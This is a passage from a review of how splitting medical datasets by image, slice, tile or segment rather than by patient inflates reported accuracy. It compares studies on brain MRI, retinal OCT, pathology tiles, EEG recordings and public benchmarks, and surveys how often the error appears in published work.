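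The patient-level cross-validation score was also too high. It was 25 points above the 42% scored on new people, even though no patient was in both training and test folds. Rumala suggests that the networks had too few people to learn from and underfitted, meaning that they missed relevant patterns. But underfitting should lower the cross-validation score too, so it doesn't explain the gap. Chance probably explains part of it, because there were only 26 new people. They may also have differed from the original 111. The patient-level split removed the largest error here but did not make the estimate accurate.

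Splitting after copying can put near-identical images in different sets, yet it gave a lower score than splitting by scan. Rumala assigned the copies by sequence number instead of at random, which may have kept many of a person's scans together. The accuracy also varied widely between folds, with a standard deviation of 12 points.

Rumala also produced heat maps of the image regions that drove the networks' answers. For correctly classified Alzheimer's scans, the maps from the split by scan were more scattered and included areas outside the brain. These few example images are weak evidence of what the networks learned, but they are consistent with the scores.

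### Slices of the retina and the breast

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected light to build a three-dimensional image of tissue. Eye clinics use it to examine the retina. Neighbouring slices of the image are only micrometres apart (about 18 in one breast dataset), so they look almost the same, including their noise.

Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, trained a small network called LightOCT on three public collections. They ran five-fold cross-validation ten times with each kind of split. They report that a record-level split inflates performance by 0.07 to 0.43. Those are not shares of accuracy but differences in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures the agreement between predictions and true classes. It is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for guessing and negative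 for predictions that are worse than guessing. If there are $K$ equally common classes and the model predicts each equally often, then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}.$$

With three classes, an accuracy of 33% gives an MCC of 0, and an accuracy of 60% gives 0.4. A difference in accuracy therefore becomes a difference in MCC that is 1.5 times as large with three classes and twice as large with two. Expressed as accuracy, the inflation that Tampu and colleagues found ranges from about 4 to 30 percentage points.

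The 30-point gap comes from a collection of 3,231 retinal images from 45 people, 15 with each of two eye diseases and 15 healthy. Accuracy was 60% with a patient-level split and 90% with a record-level split. The smallest gap in accuracy came from a network that distinguished cancer from healthy tissue in 18,480 breast tissue images from 45 people. Its accuracy was 93.5% with a patient-level split and 97.8% with a record-level split. The corresponding AUCs were 0.996 and 1.000, so a team that reported only AUC could hardly have noticed the leak.

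The third collection, by Kermany and colleagues, had been downloaded more than 14,500 times and comes in several versions with ready-made training and test sets. Tampu and colleagues checked the patient numbers in the file names and found that 92% of the test images in version 2 came from patients who also had images in the training set. Version 3 had no overlap. LightOCT scored 91% on the ready-made test set of version 2 but only 67% when Tampu and colleagues divided the same images by patient. It scored 70% on the ready-made test set of version 3. Anyone who used version 2 as supplied would have had a patient-level leak. Public brain-tumour scans have the same problem. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), 95.5% of the test images that could be traced to a patient had another slice of that patient in the training set.

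A random record-level split of version 2 gave 77%, compared with 91% from the ready-made split. Tampu and colleagues think the ready-made test set contains copies of training images as well as other images of the same patients. So the 24 points between 67% and 91% combine the effects of shared patients and shared images, and shared patients alone account for about 10 of those points.

Tampu and colleagues got 70% accuracy on version 3 with LightOCT, but the network's designers had reported about 96%, and other researchers have reported 97% to 99% with other networks. Version 3 has no patients shared between the training and test sets, so patient-level leakage can't explain the difference. Tampu and colleagues deliberately did not tune the network for each dataset, and a better-trained network might show a smaller gap between the two ways of splitting.

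### Tiles cut from microscope slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue on glass slides. A digital scan of one slide can be more than 60,000 pixels wide, which is too large for a neural network to process whole, so developers cut it into small squares called tiles. Hundreds of tiles may come from one patient.

Bussola, Maggio and colleagues (2019), in *AI slipping on tiles*, compared splitting by tile with splitting by patient on three collections: 26,174 tiles of healthy tissue from 83 donors, 2,299 tiles of heart muscle from 209 people, and 2,013 tiles of breast tumours from 82 patients. In each case they put 80% of the tiles in the training set and 20% in the test set. A large network, ResNet-152, encoded the tiles, and a small network predicted the class from its output. They also ran five-fold cross-validation ten times inside the training set, using the same kind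 of split.

On the hardest task, sorting breast tumours into eight types, average cross-validation accuracy was 67.9% when splitting by patient and 95.9% when splitting by tile. On the test set, it was 64.4% and 94.0%, respectively.

Bussola and colleagues write that scores can be inflated "up to 41%" but don't explain how they calculated it. The number matches the relative rise in cross-validation accuracy from 67.9% to 95.9%, which is 28 percentage points. Other researchers have repeated the 41% without making this distinction. Tampu and colleagues, for example, cite it alongside the 29% that Yagis and colleagues found for brain scans, which makes the inflation look larger in pathology than in MRI. In percentage points, the 28 for tumour types is close to the 27 to 30 for Alzheimer's disease.

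The other tasks had smaller gaps. Test accuracy for telling benign from malignant breast tumours was 92.4% by patient and 99.4% by tile, and for recognising heart failure it was 91.5% and 97.8%. When accuracy is this close to 100%, a gap of six or seven points is a large difference in error rate. With the split by tile, the network appears to misread about one breast tile in 167, compared with about one in 13 with the split by patient.

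For the healthy tissue, the two ways of splitting gave nearly the same score (99.8% and 99.9%). The task was to name the organ, and most donors had supplied tissue from several organs, so recognising the donor would not have identified the organ. The task was also so easy that the score without leakage was already close to 100%, which left almost no room for inflation.

Reporting results per patient doesn't remove the inflation. When Bussola and colleagues averaged the share of correct tiles over patients, the test score on the eight tumour types was still 95.0% after a split by tile, compared with 75.2% after a split by patient. In the split by tile, the model had been trained on other tiles from the test patients, and averaging its results afterwards can't undo that.

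They also found that a model can sometimes reach the inflated score with a patient-level split. When they trained ResNet-152 to recognise organs in the healthy tissue before training it on the diseased tissue, its patient-level test accuracy for heart failure rose from 91.5% to 98.2%, slightly above the 97.8% from the leaky split. Accuracy for benign and malignant tumours rose from 92.4% to 98.0%, but accuracy for the eight tumour types did not improve. A model with a record-level score of 98% could therefore be that accurate on new patients, but the score isn't evidence that it is.

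Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, tested seven of the large encoders that developers now use for pathology tiles. They used 2,770 tiles from nine slides of prostate tissue, each from a different patient. Each tile showed healthy tissue or one of three Gleason patterns, which are grades of how abnormal the glands look. A simple classifier gave each tile the most common label among its five most similar training tiles. Across the seven encoders, accuracy ranged from 72% to 80% for classifiers trained and tested on tiles from the same slide, and from 47% to 60% for classifiers trained on eight slides and tested on the ninth. Ebbert and Della Corte report gaps of 20 to 27 percentage points.

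This is a different comparison from a random split of all tiles, because each same-slide classifier learned from one slide only. Part of the gap also comes from label frequencies rather than how the tissue looks. The mix of patterns differs a lot between slides, and a classifier that learns from one slide also learns which pattern is common on it. Going by the published counts, always giving the most common label on each slide would be right about 55% of the time, while giving each slide the label most common on the other eight would be right about 46% of the time. That accounts for about nine points of the gap. Compared with that 46%, the 47% at the bottom of the cross-slide range looks very poor.

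The networks clearly encode which slide a tile comes from. A classifier could identify the correct slide out of nine for 81% to 90% of the tiles, and it still did so after Ebbert and Della Corte removed all the colour. They add that splitting by slide is not enough in ordinary prostate datasets, because one biopsy usually yields ten to twelve tissue cores, and slides of different cores from one man can end up on both sides of the split.

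### What a model learns from random labels

A higher score under a record-level split than under a patient-level split doesn't prove inflation. The record-level model may really be better because it has seen a wider range of people, in which case the patient-level score is the misleading one. The random-label test, used in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, rules this out by shuffling the diagnoses among the patients, so that the model can score clearly above guessing only by recognising patients. Bussola and colleagues shuffled the labels patient by patient, split the tiles either by tile or by patient, trained the model on the shuffled labels and scored it against the shuffled labels of the test tiles. They did this five times.

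| Task | MCC on random labels, split by tile | MCC on random labels, split by patient |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure or not | 0.107 | 0.004 |
| Benign or malignant breast tumour | 0.354 | −0.065 |
| Eight types of breast tumour | 0.234 | 0.013 |

All three intervals include zero when the data are split by patient, but none do when they are split by tile. Accuracy would have been a poor measure here. On benign and malignant tumours, the split by patient gave 56% accuracy on random labels, which looks better than chance only because one class is more common, and the MCC was slightly negative.

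Yagis and colleagues ran the test on their 200 people from OASIS. With random labels, the three networks averaged 51% accuracy when split by patient and 95% when split by slice. The slice-level average with the real diagnoses had been 97%, so the networks could score almost as well without any information about Alzheimer's disease. On two equal classes, 95% accuracy corresponds to an MCC of about 0.90, against 0.354 for the worst of Bussola's tasks. The difference may arise because eight similar slices of one brain are easier to match than tiles from different parts of a tumour.

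The random-label test shows that a leak exists and that the model can use it, but it doesn't measure how much the leak inflates results. For the eight tumour types, splitting by tile instead of by patient raised the cross-validated MCC by 0.38, while the random-label score was 0.23. For benign versus malignant tumours, the increase was 0.29 and the random-label score was 0.35. A model that has real signs of disease to learn from will use some mixture of those signs and the patients' identities, and the random-label test only measures what it does when the signs are missing.

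Tampu and colleagues tried this test, but they trained on random labels and scored the test images against the original ones. Even a network that recognised every patient perfectly would score about zero, because it would repeat each patient's random label, which matches the original only by chance. As they describe it, their version could hardly have detected shared patients. They got a p-value of 0.071 for the ready-made split of Kermany's version 2, with its 92% overlap, and much larger p-values for the other splits, and they concluded that the method needs more research. Giving every image its own random label would also spoil the test, because a patient's training images would carry contradictory labels and the network would have no consistent label to learn for that patient.

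### Seconds of brain recording

An EEG recording lasts minutes, and developers usually cut it into segments of a few seconds. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, took five-minute recordings of 49 people with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease and 49 people who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. They cut each recording into two-second segments, up to 150 per person, and trained a network on them. They copied the network's design unchanged from an earlier study and tuned no settings, so the split was the only difference between the two tests.

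Accuracy was 99.8% with ten-fold cross-validation by segment, but 53.0% by person, with an interval of 43.1% to 64.8% that includes chance. The patients with dementia were on average ten years older than the comparison group, so even a network that detected only age should have done somewhat better than chance on new people. This network apparently detected neither dementia nor age, yet it reached near-perfect scores within 15 epochs when it could recognise people from the training data.

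In a second experiment, Brookshire and colleagues used recordings from 14 people with epilepsy and trained a network to identify whether 1.5-second segments came from a seizure, as half of them did. Accuracy was 79.1% when they split the data by segment and 65.1% when they split it by person. Every patient contributed both seizure and non-seizure segments, so recognising the patient would not have given the answer, as with the smartphone volunteers in Saeb and colleagues' study. Splitting by segment still raised accuracy by 14 points. Brookshire and colleagues suggest that the network may learn what a seizure looks like in a particular patient, and that several segments may come from the same seizure.

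In the largest replication so far, *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100,000 networks of four designs on public recordings cut into windows of about four seconds. One task was to recognise Parkinson's disease among 81 people. Another was to tell Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia and healthy ageing apart among 88 people. When the data were split by window in ten-fold cross-validation, three of the four designs came close to a balanced accuracy of 100% on both of these tasks.

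With folds that kept each person together, the best design had a median of 85.4% for Parkinson's disease and 58.1% for the three-way dementia task, where guessing gives 33%. The worst designs had medians of 53.3% and 43.2%. For Parkinson's disease, the gap between record-level and person-level scores was about 15 points for one network and more than 40 for another on the same recordings. Subtracting a standard amount therefore cannot correct a published record-level score.

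A record-level split can also hide which model is best. With a split by window, three designs looked equally good. With a split by person, ShallowConvNet, the smallest of the four, was the best on every task, and one of the designs that had come close to 100% on Parkinson's disease was barely better than guessing. Del Pup and colleagues also included a task in which people moved or imagined moving their left or right fist. Every participant did all of these, and the gap between the two splits was much smaller.

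Even these patient-level scores are slightly too high. Del Pup and colleagues used the same fold for early stopping and for the final score to see how much this matters. When they separated the two with nested cross-validation, the median score was lower for most groups of test subjects. The gaps they found between the splits are therefore, if anything, slightly too small.

A model with a near-perfect score on a segment-level split may still classify new patients fairly well, as with Ugail and colleagues' depression recordings, or may have no ability to do so, as in Brookshire and colleagues' Alzheimer's experiment.

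### The comparisons side by side

The table gives test accuracy unless it names another measure, and the gap is in percentage points. Yagis and colleagues' scores are averages over three networks, and Bussola and colleagues' scores come from the single 20% test set. Patient-level scores from 2023 and earlier are historical, since newer models might do better on the same patients. The gaps don't come from a random sample of medical research. People run these experiments to demonstrate the problem, and both Yagis and Brookshire started from published designs whose results they suspected, so an average of the last column would probably overstate the typical inflation.

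| Year | Study | Task | People / records | Model | By patient | By record | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* | Alzheimer's, MRI slices | 666 / not given | Image network | 79% (balanced) | 100% (balanced) | 21 |
| 2019 | Bussola and colleagues | Organ, tissue tiles | 83 / 26,174 | ResNet-152 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.1 |
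| 2019 | Bussola and colleagues | Heart failure, tissue tiles | 209 / 2,299 | ResNet-152 | 91.5% | 97.8% | 6.3 |
| 2019 | Bussola and colleagues | Benign or malignant breast tumour | 82 / 2,013 | ResNet-152 | 92.4% | 99.4% | 7.0 |
| 2019 | Bussola and colleagues | Eight types of breast tumour | 82 / 2,013 | ResNet-152 | 64.4% | 94.0% | 29.6 |
| 2021 | Yagis and colleagues | Alzheimer's, OASIS slices | 200 / 1,600 | VGG16, ResNet-18 | 67.0% | 96.7% | 29.7 |
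| 2021 | Yagis and colleagues | Alzheimer's, small OASIS subsets | 34 / 272 | VGG16, ResNet-18 | 55.4% | 99.2% | 43.8 |
| 2021 | Yagis and colleagues | Alzheimer's, ADNI slices | 200 / 1,600 | VGG16, ResNet-18 | 68.4% | 95.8% | 27.4 |
| 2021 | Yagis and colleagues | Parkinson's, PPMI slices | 200 / 1,600 | VGG16, ResNet-18 | 47.7% | 94.8% | 47.1 |
| 2021 | Yagis and colleagues | Parkinson's, Versilia slices | 34 / 272 | VGG16, ResNet-18 | 49.4% | 95.5% | 46.1 |
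| 2022 | Tampu and colleagues | Breast cancer, OCT | 45 / 18,480 | LightOCT | 93.5% | 97.8% | 4.3 |
| 2022 | Tampu and colleagues | Three retinal classes, OCT | 45 / 3,231 | LightOCT | 60.3% | 89.9% | 29.6 |
| 2022 | Tampu and colleagues | Four retinal classes, Kermany version 3 | 5,319 / 109,312 | LightOCT | 67.1% | 73.8% | 6.7 |
| 2023 | Rumala | Alzheimer's, repeat 3D scans | 111 / 350 | 3D DenseNet121 | 67.1% | 97.3% | 30.2 |
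| 2024 | Brookshire and colleagues | Alzheimer's, EEG segments | 98 / up to 14,700 | Small EEG network | 53.0% | 99.8% | 46.8 |
| 2024 | Brookshire and colleagues | Seizures, EEG segments | 14 / about 3,800 | Small EEG network | 65.1% | 79.1% | 14.0 |
| 2025 | Del Pup and colleagues | Parkinson's, EEG windows | 81 / 8,608 | ShallowConvNet | 85.4% (balanced) | near 100% (balanced) | about 15 |
| 2025 | Del Pup and colleagues | Two dementias or healthy, EEG windows | 88 / 17,252 | ShallowConvNet | 58.1% (balanced) | near 100% (balanced) | about 40 |
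| 2026 | Ugail and colleagues | Depression, EEG segments | 63 / 8,267 | Classifier on signal strength | AUC 0.939 | AUC 0.9996 | 0.06 in AUC |

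## Why is the inflation large in some studies and small in others?

Splitting by record raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points for Bussola and colleagues' organ classifier and by 47 points for Yagis and colleagues' Parkinson's networks. Of three 2026 audits of public datasets, two measured effects near the low end of that range. The third seemed to find none, but its experiment could not have detected patient-level leakage.

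### Leukaemia cells: 0.04 in AUC

C-NMC 2019 is a public collection of microscope images of single white blood cells. Developers use it to train programs that detect acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Its training data contain 10,661 images from 73 people, an average of about 146 cells per person, so after a random split practically every test cell comes from a person whose other cells are in the training set.

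*A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* measured the effect with a network trained only on ordinary photographs. The network turned each cell image into 1,280 numbers, and two standard classifiers learned from those numbers to separate leukaemic from normal cells. Their AUCs were 0.920 and 0.916 with a random split, and 0.880 and 0.878 with a patient-level split.

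The study kept the network's weights fixed and describes the resulting "frozen features" as a conservative probe of leakage. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training images, so a network can learn details specific to one patient, such as the tint of the stain on their slide. When the weights are frozen, only the small classifier on top can learn anything about the patients, and it must do so from features that were useful for sorting photographs.

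A fine-tuned network could therefore plausibly show a larger gap on the same cells, but the study did not test this. Frozen features can still contain a lot of information about a patient's identity. Bajar and colleagues' best unmodified encoder matched 92% of brain scans to the right person, and Bussola and colleagues found their 30-point gap with a small network on top of an encoder. So 0.04 may be a lower bound on the gap for this network on these cells, but it is weak evidence about other datasets.

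The study also uses the result to explain why published scores on C-NMC 2019 are so high. One earlier paper with a random image-level split reported 97.9% accuracy, while the best network in the audit averaged 81.8% on 28 people outside its training data. Leakage probably accounts for some of the difference, but the two studies used different networks and different test patients. The two frozen-feature classifiers had AUCs of only 0.744 and 0.781 on those 28 people, which is 0.10 to 0.14 below their patient-level cross-validation scores and a larger drop than the inflation from leakage.

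### Two eyes per patient: 1.2 points

ODIR-5K contains photographs of both retinas of 3,358 patients, with a doctor's notes on each eye. If the photographs are split randomly 70/15/15, most test eyes have the same patient's other eye in the training set. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much training on the other eye helps the model.

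The obvious experiment is to train one model on each kind of split and compare their test scores. But the two test sets would then contain different patients, and a change of test patients can easily move an AUC by more than a point. Ullah and colleagues avoided this with a matched-cohort design, which scores both models on the same eyes:

1. They set aside 500 test patients and trained the first model on both eyes of 2,332 other patients, or 4,664 eyes.
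2. They chose 362 of the 500 test patients and moved their left eyes into the second model's training set. To keep its size at 4,664, they took out 362 other left eyes.
3. They scored both models on the right eyes of those 362 patients, whose left eyes only the second model had been trained on.
4. They also scored both models on all 276 eyes of the other 138 test patients, who were new to both.

They repeated steps 2 to 4 with three random seeds. On the exposed eyes, the second model's AUC, averaged over eight diagnostic categories, was 0.925, against 0.913 for the first. This gain of 0.012 ranged from 0.010 to 0.014 across the seeds. On patients who were new to both models, the second model's AUC was 0.004 lower on average. The second model was therefore better only on patients whose other eye it had been trained on.

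The evidence is only suggestive. Ullah and colleagues tested the gain for significance with one seed, and it could have been chance (p = 0.174). The agreement between seeds is weaker support than it looks, because every comparison used the same first model and drew on the same 500 patients. The first model also trained for 15 epochs and the second for 12, a difference that the comparison on new patients partly corrects for.

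The effect should be small here because each test eye has only one sibling, which often has a different diagnosis. On average across the disease categories, 43.6% of patients with a disease had it in only one eye. A model that recognised a patient and repeated the other eye's label would make many mistakes.

Many other studies of ODIR-5K copy the patient's diagnoses to both eyes. Because the two labels are then identical, recognising the patient would help a model more, and a random split might inflate the score by more than 1.2 points, though nobody has measured this. Copying the labels may also lower performance even when the split is by patient. In Ullah and colleagues' main experiment, which used a patient-level split, the AUC was 0.884 with copied labels and 0.911 with labels specific to each eye, although the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

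### Brain tumours: a score that did not fall

The most widely used public collection for classifying brain tumours on MRI slices merges three older ones, Figshare, SARTAJ and Br35H. It is already split into about 5,600 training images and 1,600 test images, covering three types of tumour and "no tumour". The files have no patient identifiers. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* examined the collection for three problems.

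To find duplicates, the researchers shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels and computed the correlation between each test image and each training image. They counted a correlation of 0.98 or more as a near-duplicate, meaning the same scan saved again with a different size or compression. Of the 1,600 test images, 460 (28.8%) had a near-duplicate in the training set. A perceptual hash, a common tool that reduces each image to a short code, was useless for this because scans of the same body part look so alike. It flagged 93% of the test images in a collection of chest X-rays that had no duplicates.

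Figshare's original release gives a patient number for each of its 3,064 slices, which come from 233 people. Of the 1,600 test images, 201 could be matched to that release, and 192 of those (95.5%) had another slice from the same patient in the training set.

The researchers trained a classifier only on file properties, such as headers, pixel dimensions, file size and compression settings, not on the images. It separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Their best network trained on the images reached 0.989, and a fine-tuned ResNet-50 reached 0.967.

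The headers predict the diagnosis because of source-label confounding, in which a record's source predicts its diagnosis. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, independently traced the images and found that 391 of the 400 "no tumour" test images came from Br35H and none came from Figshare. A network never reads the headers, but sharpness, framing and brightness also differ between sources. A high score on this collection could therefore come from recognising either tumours or Br35H images, although the header result doesn't prove that networks use these cues.

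Merging datasets also makes some tests look external when they are not. About 83% of SARTAJ's images are in the merged collection, so a model trained on that collection and "externally validated" on SARTAJ is tested mostly on images from the same collection.

The researchers then trained nine kinds of network on the official training set and scored each on the test set with and without the 460 near-twins. Removing the near-twins raised balanced accuracy by an average of 0.009. The best network scored 0.950 both times, and the weakest rose from 0.589 to 0.622.

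These results do not show that leakage is harmless on this collection. The researchers removed only near-duplicate images. Different slices of one brain are not near-duplicates, so the 1,140 remaining images could still include many patients from the training set. They also did not retrain any network on a patient-level split, so there is no score without patient overlap to compare with. The researchers could trace only 201 test images, so it is unknown how many patients the other 1,399 share with the training set.

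The near-twins may also have been harder to classify than the other images, which would hide any benefit from having trained on them. The researchers tried to check this with two models that had not been trained on these collections. BiomedCLIP, a model for biomedical images, scored 3.5 points higher on the near-twins than on the rest, while CLIP, a general-purpose model, scored 10.1 points lower. Because the two results disagreed, the researchers abandoned the check. They rightly concluded that a steady score after deduplication does not show that a benchmark is reliable.

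### Two studies that went further

Asare removed more images from a newer release of the same test set, taking out both near-duplicates and every image known to share a patient with the training data. This left 773 images, and the accuracy of six modern networks fell by 3.5 to 4.2 points, to between 90.3% and 91.7%.

Removing the shared patients also changed the mix of sources, so the drop in accuracy may not be the missing inflation. Figshare is the only source with patient numbers, so the removal took out nearly all of its images. The six networks got 98% to 99.7% of the Figshare images right, but only 80% to 85% of the SARTAJ images. The most accurate network made only 4 of its 71 errors on the 827 removed images. Those images may have been easy because the network had trained on the same patients, or they may have been easy anyway.

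The errors suggest that the networks may have relied on the source of the images. The most accurate network classified every "no tumour" image correctly, so all 38 of its errors on Br35H images were on the 96 that show a tumour. In the training set, 93% of the Br35H images were "no tumour". A network that treated the appearance of Br35H images as a sign that there was no tumour would make errors like these, although in at least 15 of the 38, the most accurate network mistook one type of tumour for another.

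Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, ran the experiment that the October audit lacked. They used the original Figshare slices, found no exact duplicates among them, and trained four networks on both patient-level and slice-level splits, with the same number of images of each class in each fold. Balanced accuracy was 92.5% to 94.6% by patient and 96.7% to 98.2% by slice. The gap was 3.2 to 4.6 points and persisted for the two networks they retrained with other seeds. Patient-level leakage can therefore inflate scores even in a dataset without exact duplicates.

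They also kept the test slices fixed and replaced some training slices, either with slices from the test patients or with slices from different patients who had the same type of tumour. When every eligible test patient had slices in the training set, balanced accuracy was 0.2 to 5.9 points higher than when the replacements came from different patients, depending on the network and fold. Only the largest difference was significant after correction.

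Li and Oluwadare report that the inflation did not consistently increase with the share of test patients who also had slices in the training set. Patient-level leakage would produce this result, because they measured the gain only in those patients. If a patient's score rises because the model trained on that patient's own slices, training on slices from other test patients should make no difference.

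### What sets the size of the gap

A gap in percentage points can be small simply because the patient-level score is already high. It helps to ask how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the record-level split removes:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{record-level score} - \text{patient-level score}}{1 - \text{patient-level score}}$$

The table applies this to eight comparisons. Accuracy and AUC are different scales, so only large differences between rows mean much.

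| Study | Task | People | Records per person | By patient | By record | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookshire and colleagues | Alzheimer's, EEG segments | 98 | up to 150 | 53.0% | 99.8% | nearly all |
| Yagis and colleagues | Alzheimer's, OASIS slices | 200 | 8 | 67.0% | 96.7% | 90% |
| Li and Oluwadare, ResNet50 | Type of brain tumour | 233 | about 13 | 93.9% | 98.2% | 70% |
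| Datta and Miranda Soberanis | Parkinson's, voice | 32 | 6–7 | AUC 0.780 | AUC 0.892 | 51% |
| Brookshire and colleagues | Seizures, EEG segments | 14 | about 270 | 65.1% | 79.1% | 40% |
| *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark* | Leukaemia cells | 73 | about 146 | AUC 0.880 | AUC 0.920 | 33% |
| Tampu and colleagues | Four retinal classes | 5,319 | about 21 | 67.1% | 73.8% | 20% |
| Ullah and colleagues | Eye diseases | 3,332 | 2 | AUC 0.913 | AUC 0.925 | 14% |

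For brain tumours, the gap between the slice-level and patient-level splits is only four points, but that is 70% of the patient-level error. A larger gap was possible in studies with larger patient-level errors.

**Number of patients.** The gap shrank as Saeb and colleagues added people to their simulation, and it was smaller with 200 people from OASIS than with 34. Most of the narrowing in the OASIS experiment came from a better patient-level score, so adding patients helped mainly by producing a better model.

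The more records each patient has, the more likely it is that a test record has another record from the same patient in the training set, as the exposure formula shows. The effect on the size of the inflation is mostly inferred, because none of the studies in the table varied the number of records per patient while holding everything else fixed, and the table shows no clear trend. Beyond about five records per patient, nearly every test record already has a match in training, so more records can add to the inflation only by making a patient easier to recognise.

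Experiments disagree on whether similarity between records increases the inflation. In Tampu and colleagues' retinal images, scores were 14 points higher with the ready-made split, which probably contained copies, than with a random one. In the brain-tumour audit, near-identical images did not visibly raise scores. Li and Oluwadare's results show that leakage can occur without near-identical images.

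Del Pup and colleagues found very different gaps with different networks on the same recordings, so the model clearly matters. It is less certain that the networks' capacity is the reason. Their smallest network had the smallest gap, but this was because it classified new people best.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, tested a rival explanation, which is that patient-level scores are low only because the model is too simple. With a penalised linear model, the AUC for detecting Parkinson's disease from voice recordings was 0.892 by recording and 0.780 by person. A random forest, which is more flexible, did not recover the lost accuracy on the same patient-level folds. (The two voice protocols also differed in how they weighted the classes and how much data they used for training, so the split may not explain the whole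 gap.)

Their second dataset had 42 people with about 140 recordings each, and the task was to predict the severity of each person's symptoms. The model explained 10.5% of the variation when they split by recording, but did worse than predicting the overall average when they split by person. This inflation is small for so many recordings per person, probably because the model was linear. Its inputs included age and sex, which together nearly identify each of the 42 people, but a linear model can only add up contributions from its inputs and cannot learn a separate answer for each person. A flexible model would probably have gained much more from a record-level split, though this is an inference, since they fitted the random forest only to the patient-level folds.

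Inflation may depend partly on whether all of a patient's samples have the same label. The random-label tests are strong experimental evidence that a constant label is enough to cause large inflation, since networks scored 95% on OASIS slices with random diagnoses. The evidence that a varying label reduces inflation comes from comparing tasks that also differ in other ways. The gap was much smaller for seizures than for Alzheimer's disease in Brookshire and colleagues' experiments, and it was small for the two eyes of one patient. No study on real data seems to have changed only whether the label varies within a patient.

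**Other shortcuts.** If a model can already score highly by recognising an image's source, recognising the patient adds little. This may be why the near-twins made no difference in the brain-tumour audit. Its researchers offer this as one of three possible explanations, but no experiment has isolated the effect. Asare's results fit it. The networks scored 98.3% to 99.4% on validation images that shared no duplicate groups or known patients with the training images but came from the same mix of sources. They scored 94.5% to 95.6% on the official test set, which shared many patients with the training images but had a different mix of sources.

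A small gap between record-level and patient-level scores can mean that leakage had little effect, or that something else inflated both scores. Asare's six networks scored within about one point of each other on the official test set. Their accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 95.0% on 1,675 images from a separately published collection, after Asare had removed duplicates of the original data.

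## How common is the error, and what do journals and regulators require?

Record-level splits were common in the 2010s, when nearly half of the papers in one survey of wearable-sensor research used them. They seem to have become rarer in brain imaging since then. In many other fields the rate is unknown, because researchers report a ratio such as 70/15/15 without saying whether they divided images or patients. Newer guidelines ask them to state which, but a team can fully follow the main reporting checklists and still split by record.

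### Counting the papers

Saeb and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers from 2010 onwards that had "wearable", "smartphone" or "accelerometer" in the title and mentioned cross-validation and a clinical use. They screened the first 200 of the 369 results, read 87 in full, and kept 62 that predicted a clinical or rehabilitation outcome and had more than one record per person. Of these, 28 (45%) split their data by record and 34 by person.

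The true rate could be higher or lower. Saeb and colleagues excluded papers whose type of split they could not determine, and those papers may well make the error more often than average. They also classed a paper as record-level if its authors reported randomly splitting the whole dataset, which could include a few teams that split by person but described it loosely. Even if the 62 papers were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from 33% to 57%.

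Among the 47 papers with an extractable accuracy, the median error was 5.6% in those that split by record and 13.0% in those that split by person. The papers tackled different problems, so the difference isn't a clean measure of how much splitting by record inflates accuracy, but it is in the same direction as in experiments that change only the split. Other researchers don't seem to have discounted the record-split results, since the median paper had 9.0 citations if it split by record and 10.5 if it split by person.

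In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, Wen and colleagues write that more than half of the papers they surveyed may have suffered from data leakage, the most quoted figure for brain imaging. They searched PubMed and Scopus up to January 2019 and found 32 studies that trained a convolutional network directly on MRI scans. Seven had clear leakage, and another ten gave too little detail to rule it out.

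However, those 17 studies had several different faults. Besides splitting scans or slices of one person across sets, Wen and colleagues looked for three others:

- **Late split:** the researchers made altered copies of images, selected features or pre-trained part of the model before setting the test data aside.
- **Biased transfer learning:** the researchers started from a network that had already been trained on some of the test subjects for a related task.
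- **No independent test set:** the researchers tuned the model on the same data that they used for the final score.

According to their table, only nine of the 17 had a possible wrong split, six clear and three uncertain. One of the six is the study in which Bäckström and colleagues leaked data on purpose and found that it raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. Without that study, 16 of the 32 papers had possible leakage. Eight papers, a quarter of the total, may have split the data wrongly, including five that clearly did.

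Among studies that reported accuracy for distinguishing Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, the 13 with no detected leakage reported accuracies from 76% to 91%. Of the five with a clearly or possibly wrong split, three reported 96% or more.

In *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, Young, Gates and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 studies found by searching three databases up to May 2025. They rated 27 as low risk because the papers confirmed a split by person, 11 as moderate risk because the description was ambiguous, and six as high risk for reasons such as splitting by slice or having no hold-out set. Mean accuracy was 78.5% in the low-risk studies, 91.3% in the moderate-risk studies and 97.1% in the high-risk studies. The higher accuracy of the moderate-risk studies suggests that some of them had leaks too, although the studies also differed in their data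 and tasks.

Young and colleagues report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 (two of three studies) to 9.5% in 2022–2023 (which works out at two of 21). Two of the other 20 studies, from 2020, 2021 and 2024, were also high-risk, so the share did not visibly improve after 2020. Wen and colleagues' 32 papers are a better baseline for the 2010s. The drop from their quarter to the roughly one in ten that Young and colleagues found from 2020 onwards suggests a real but smaller decline. But the two groups used different definitions, and Young and colleagues excluded papers that gave too little detail to assess, which probably lowered their count.

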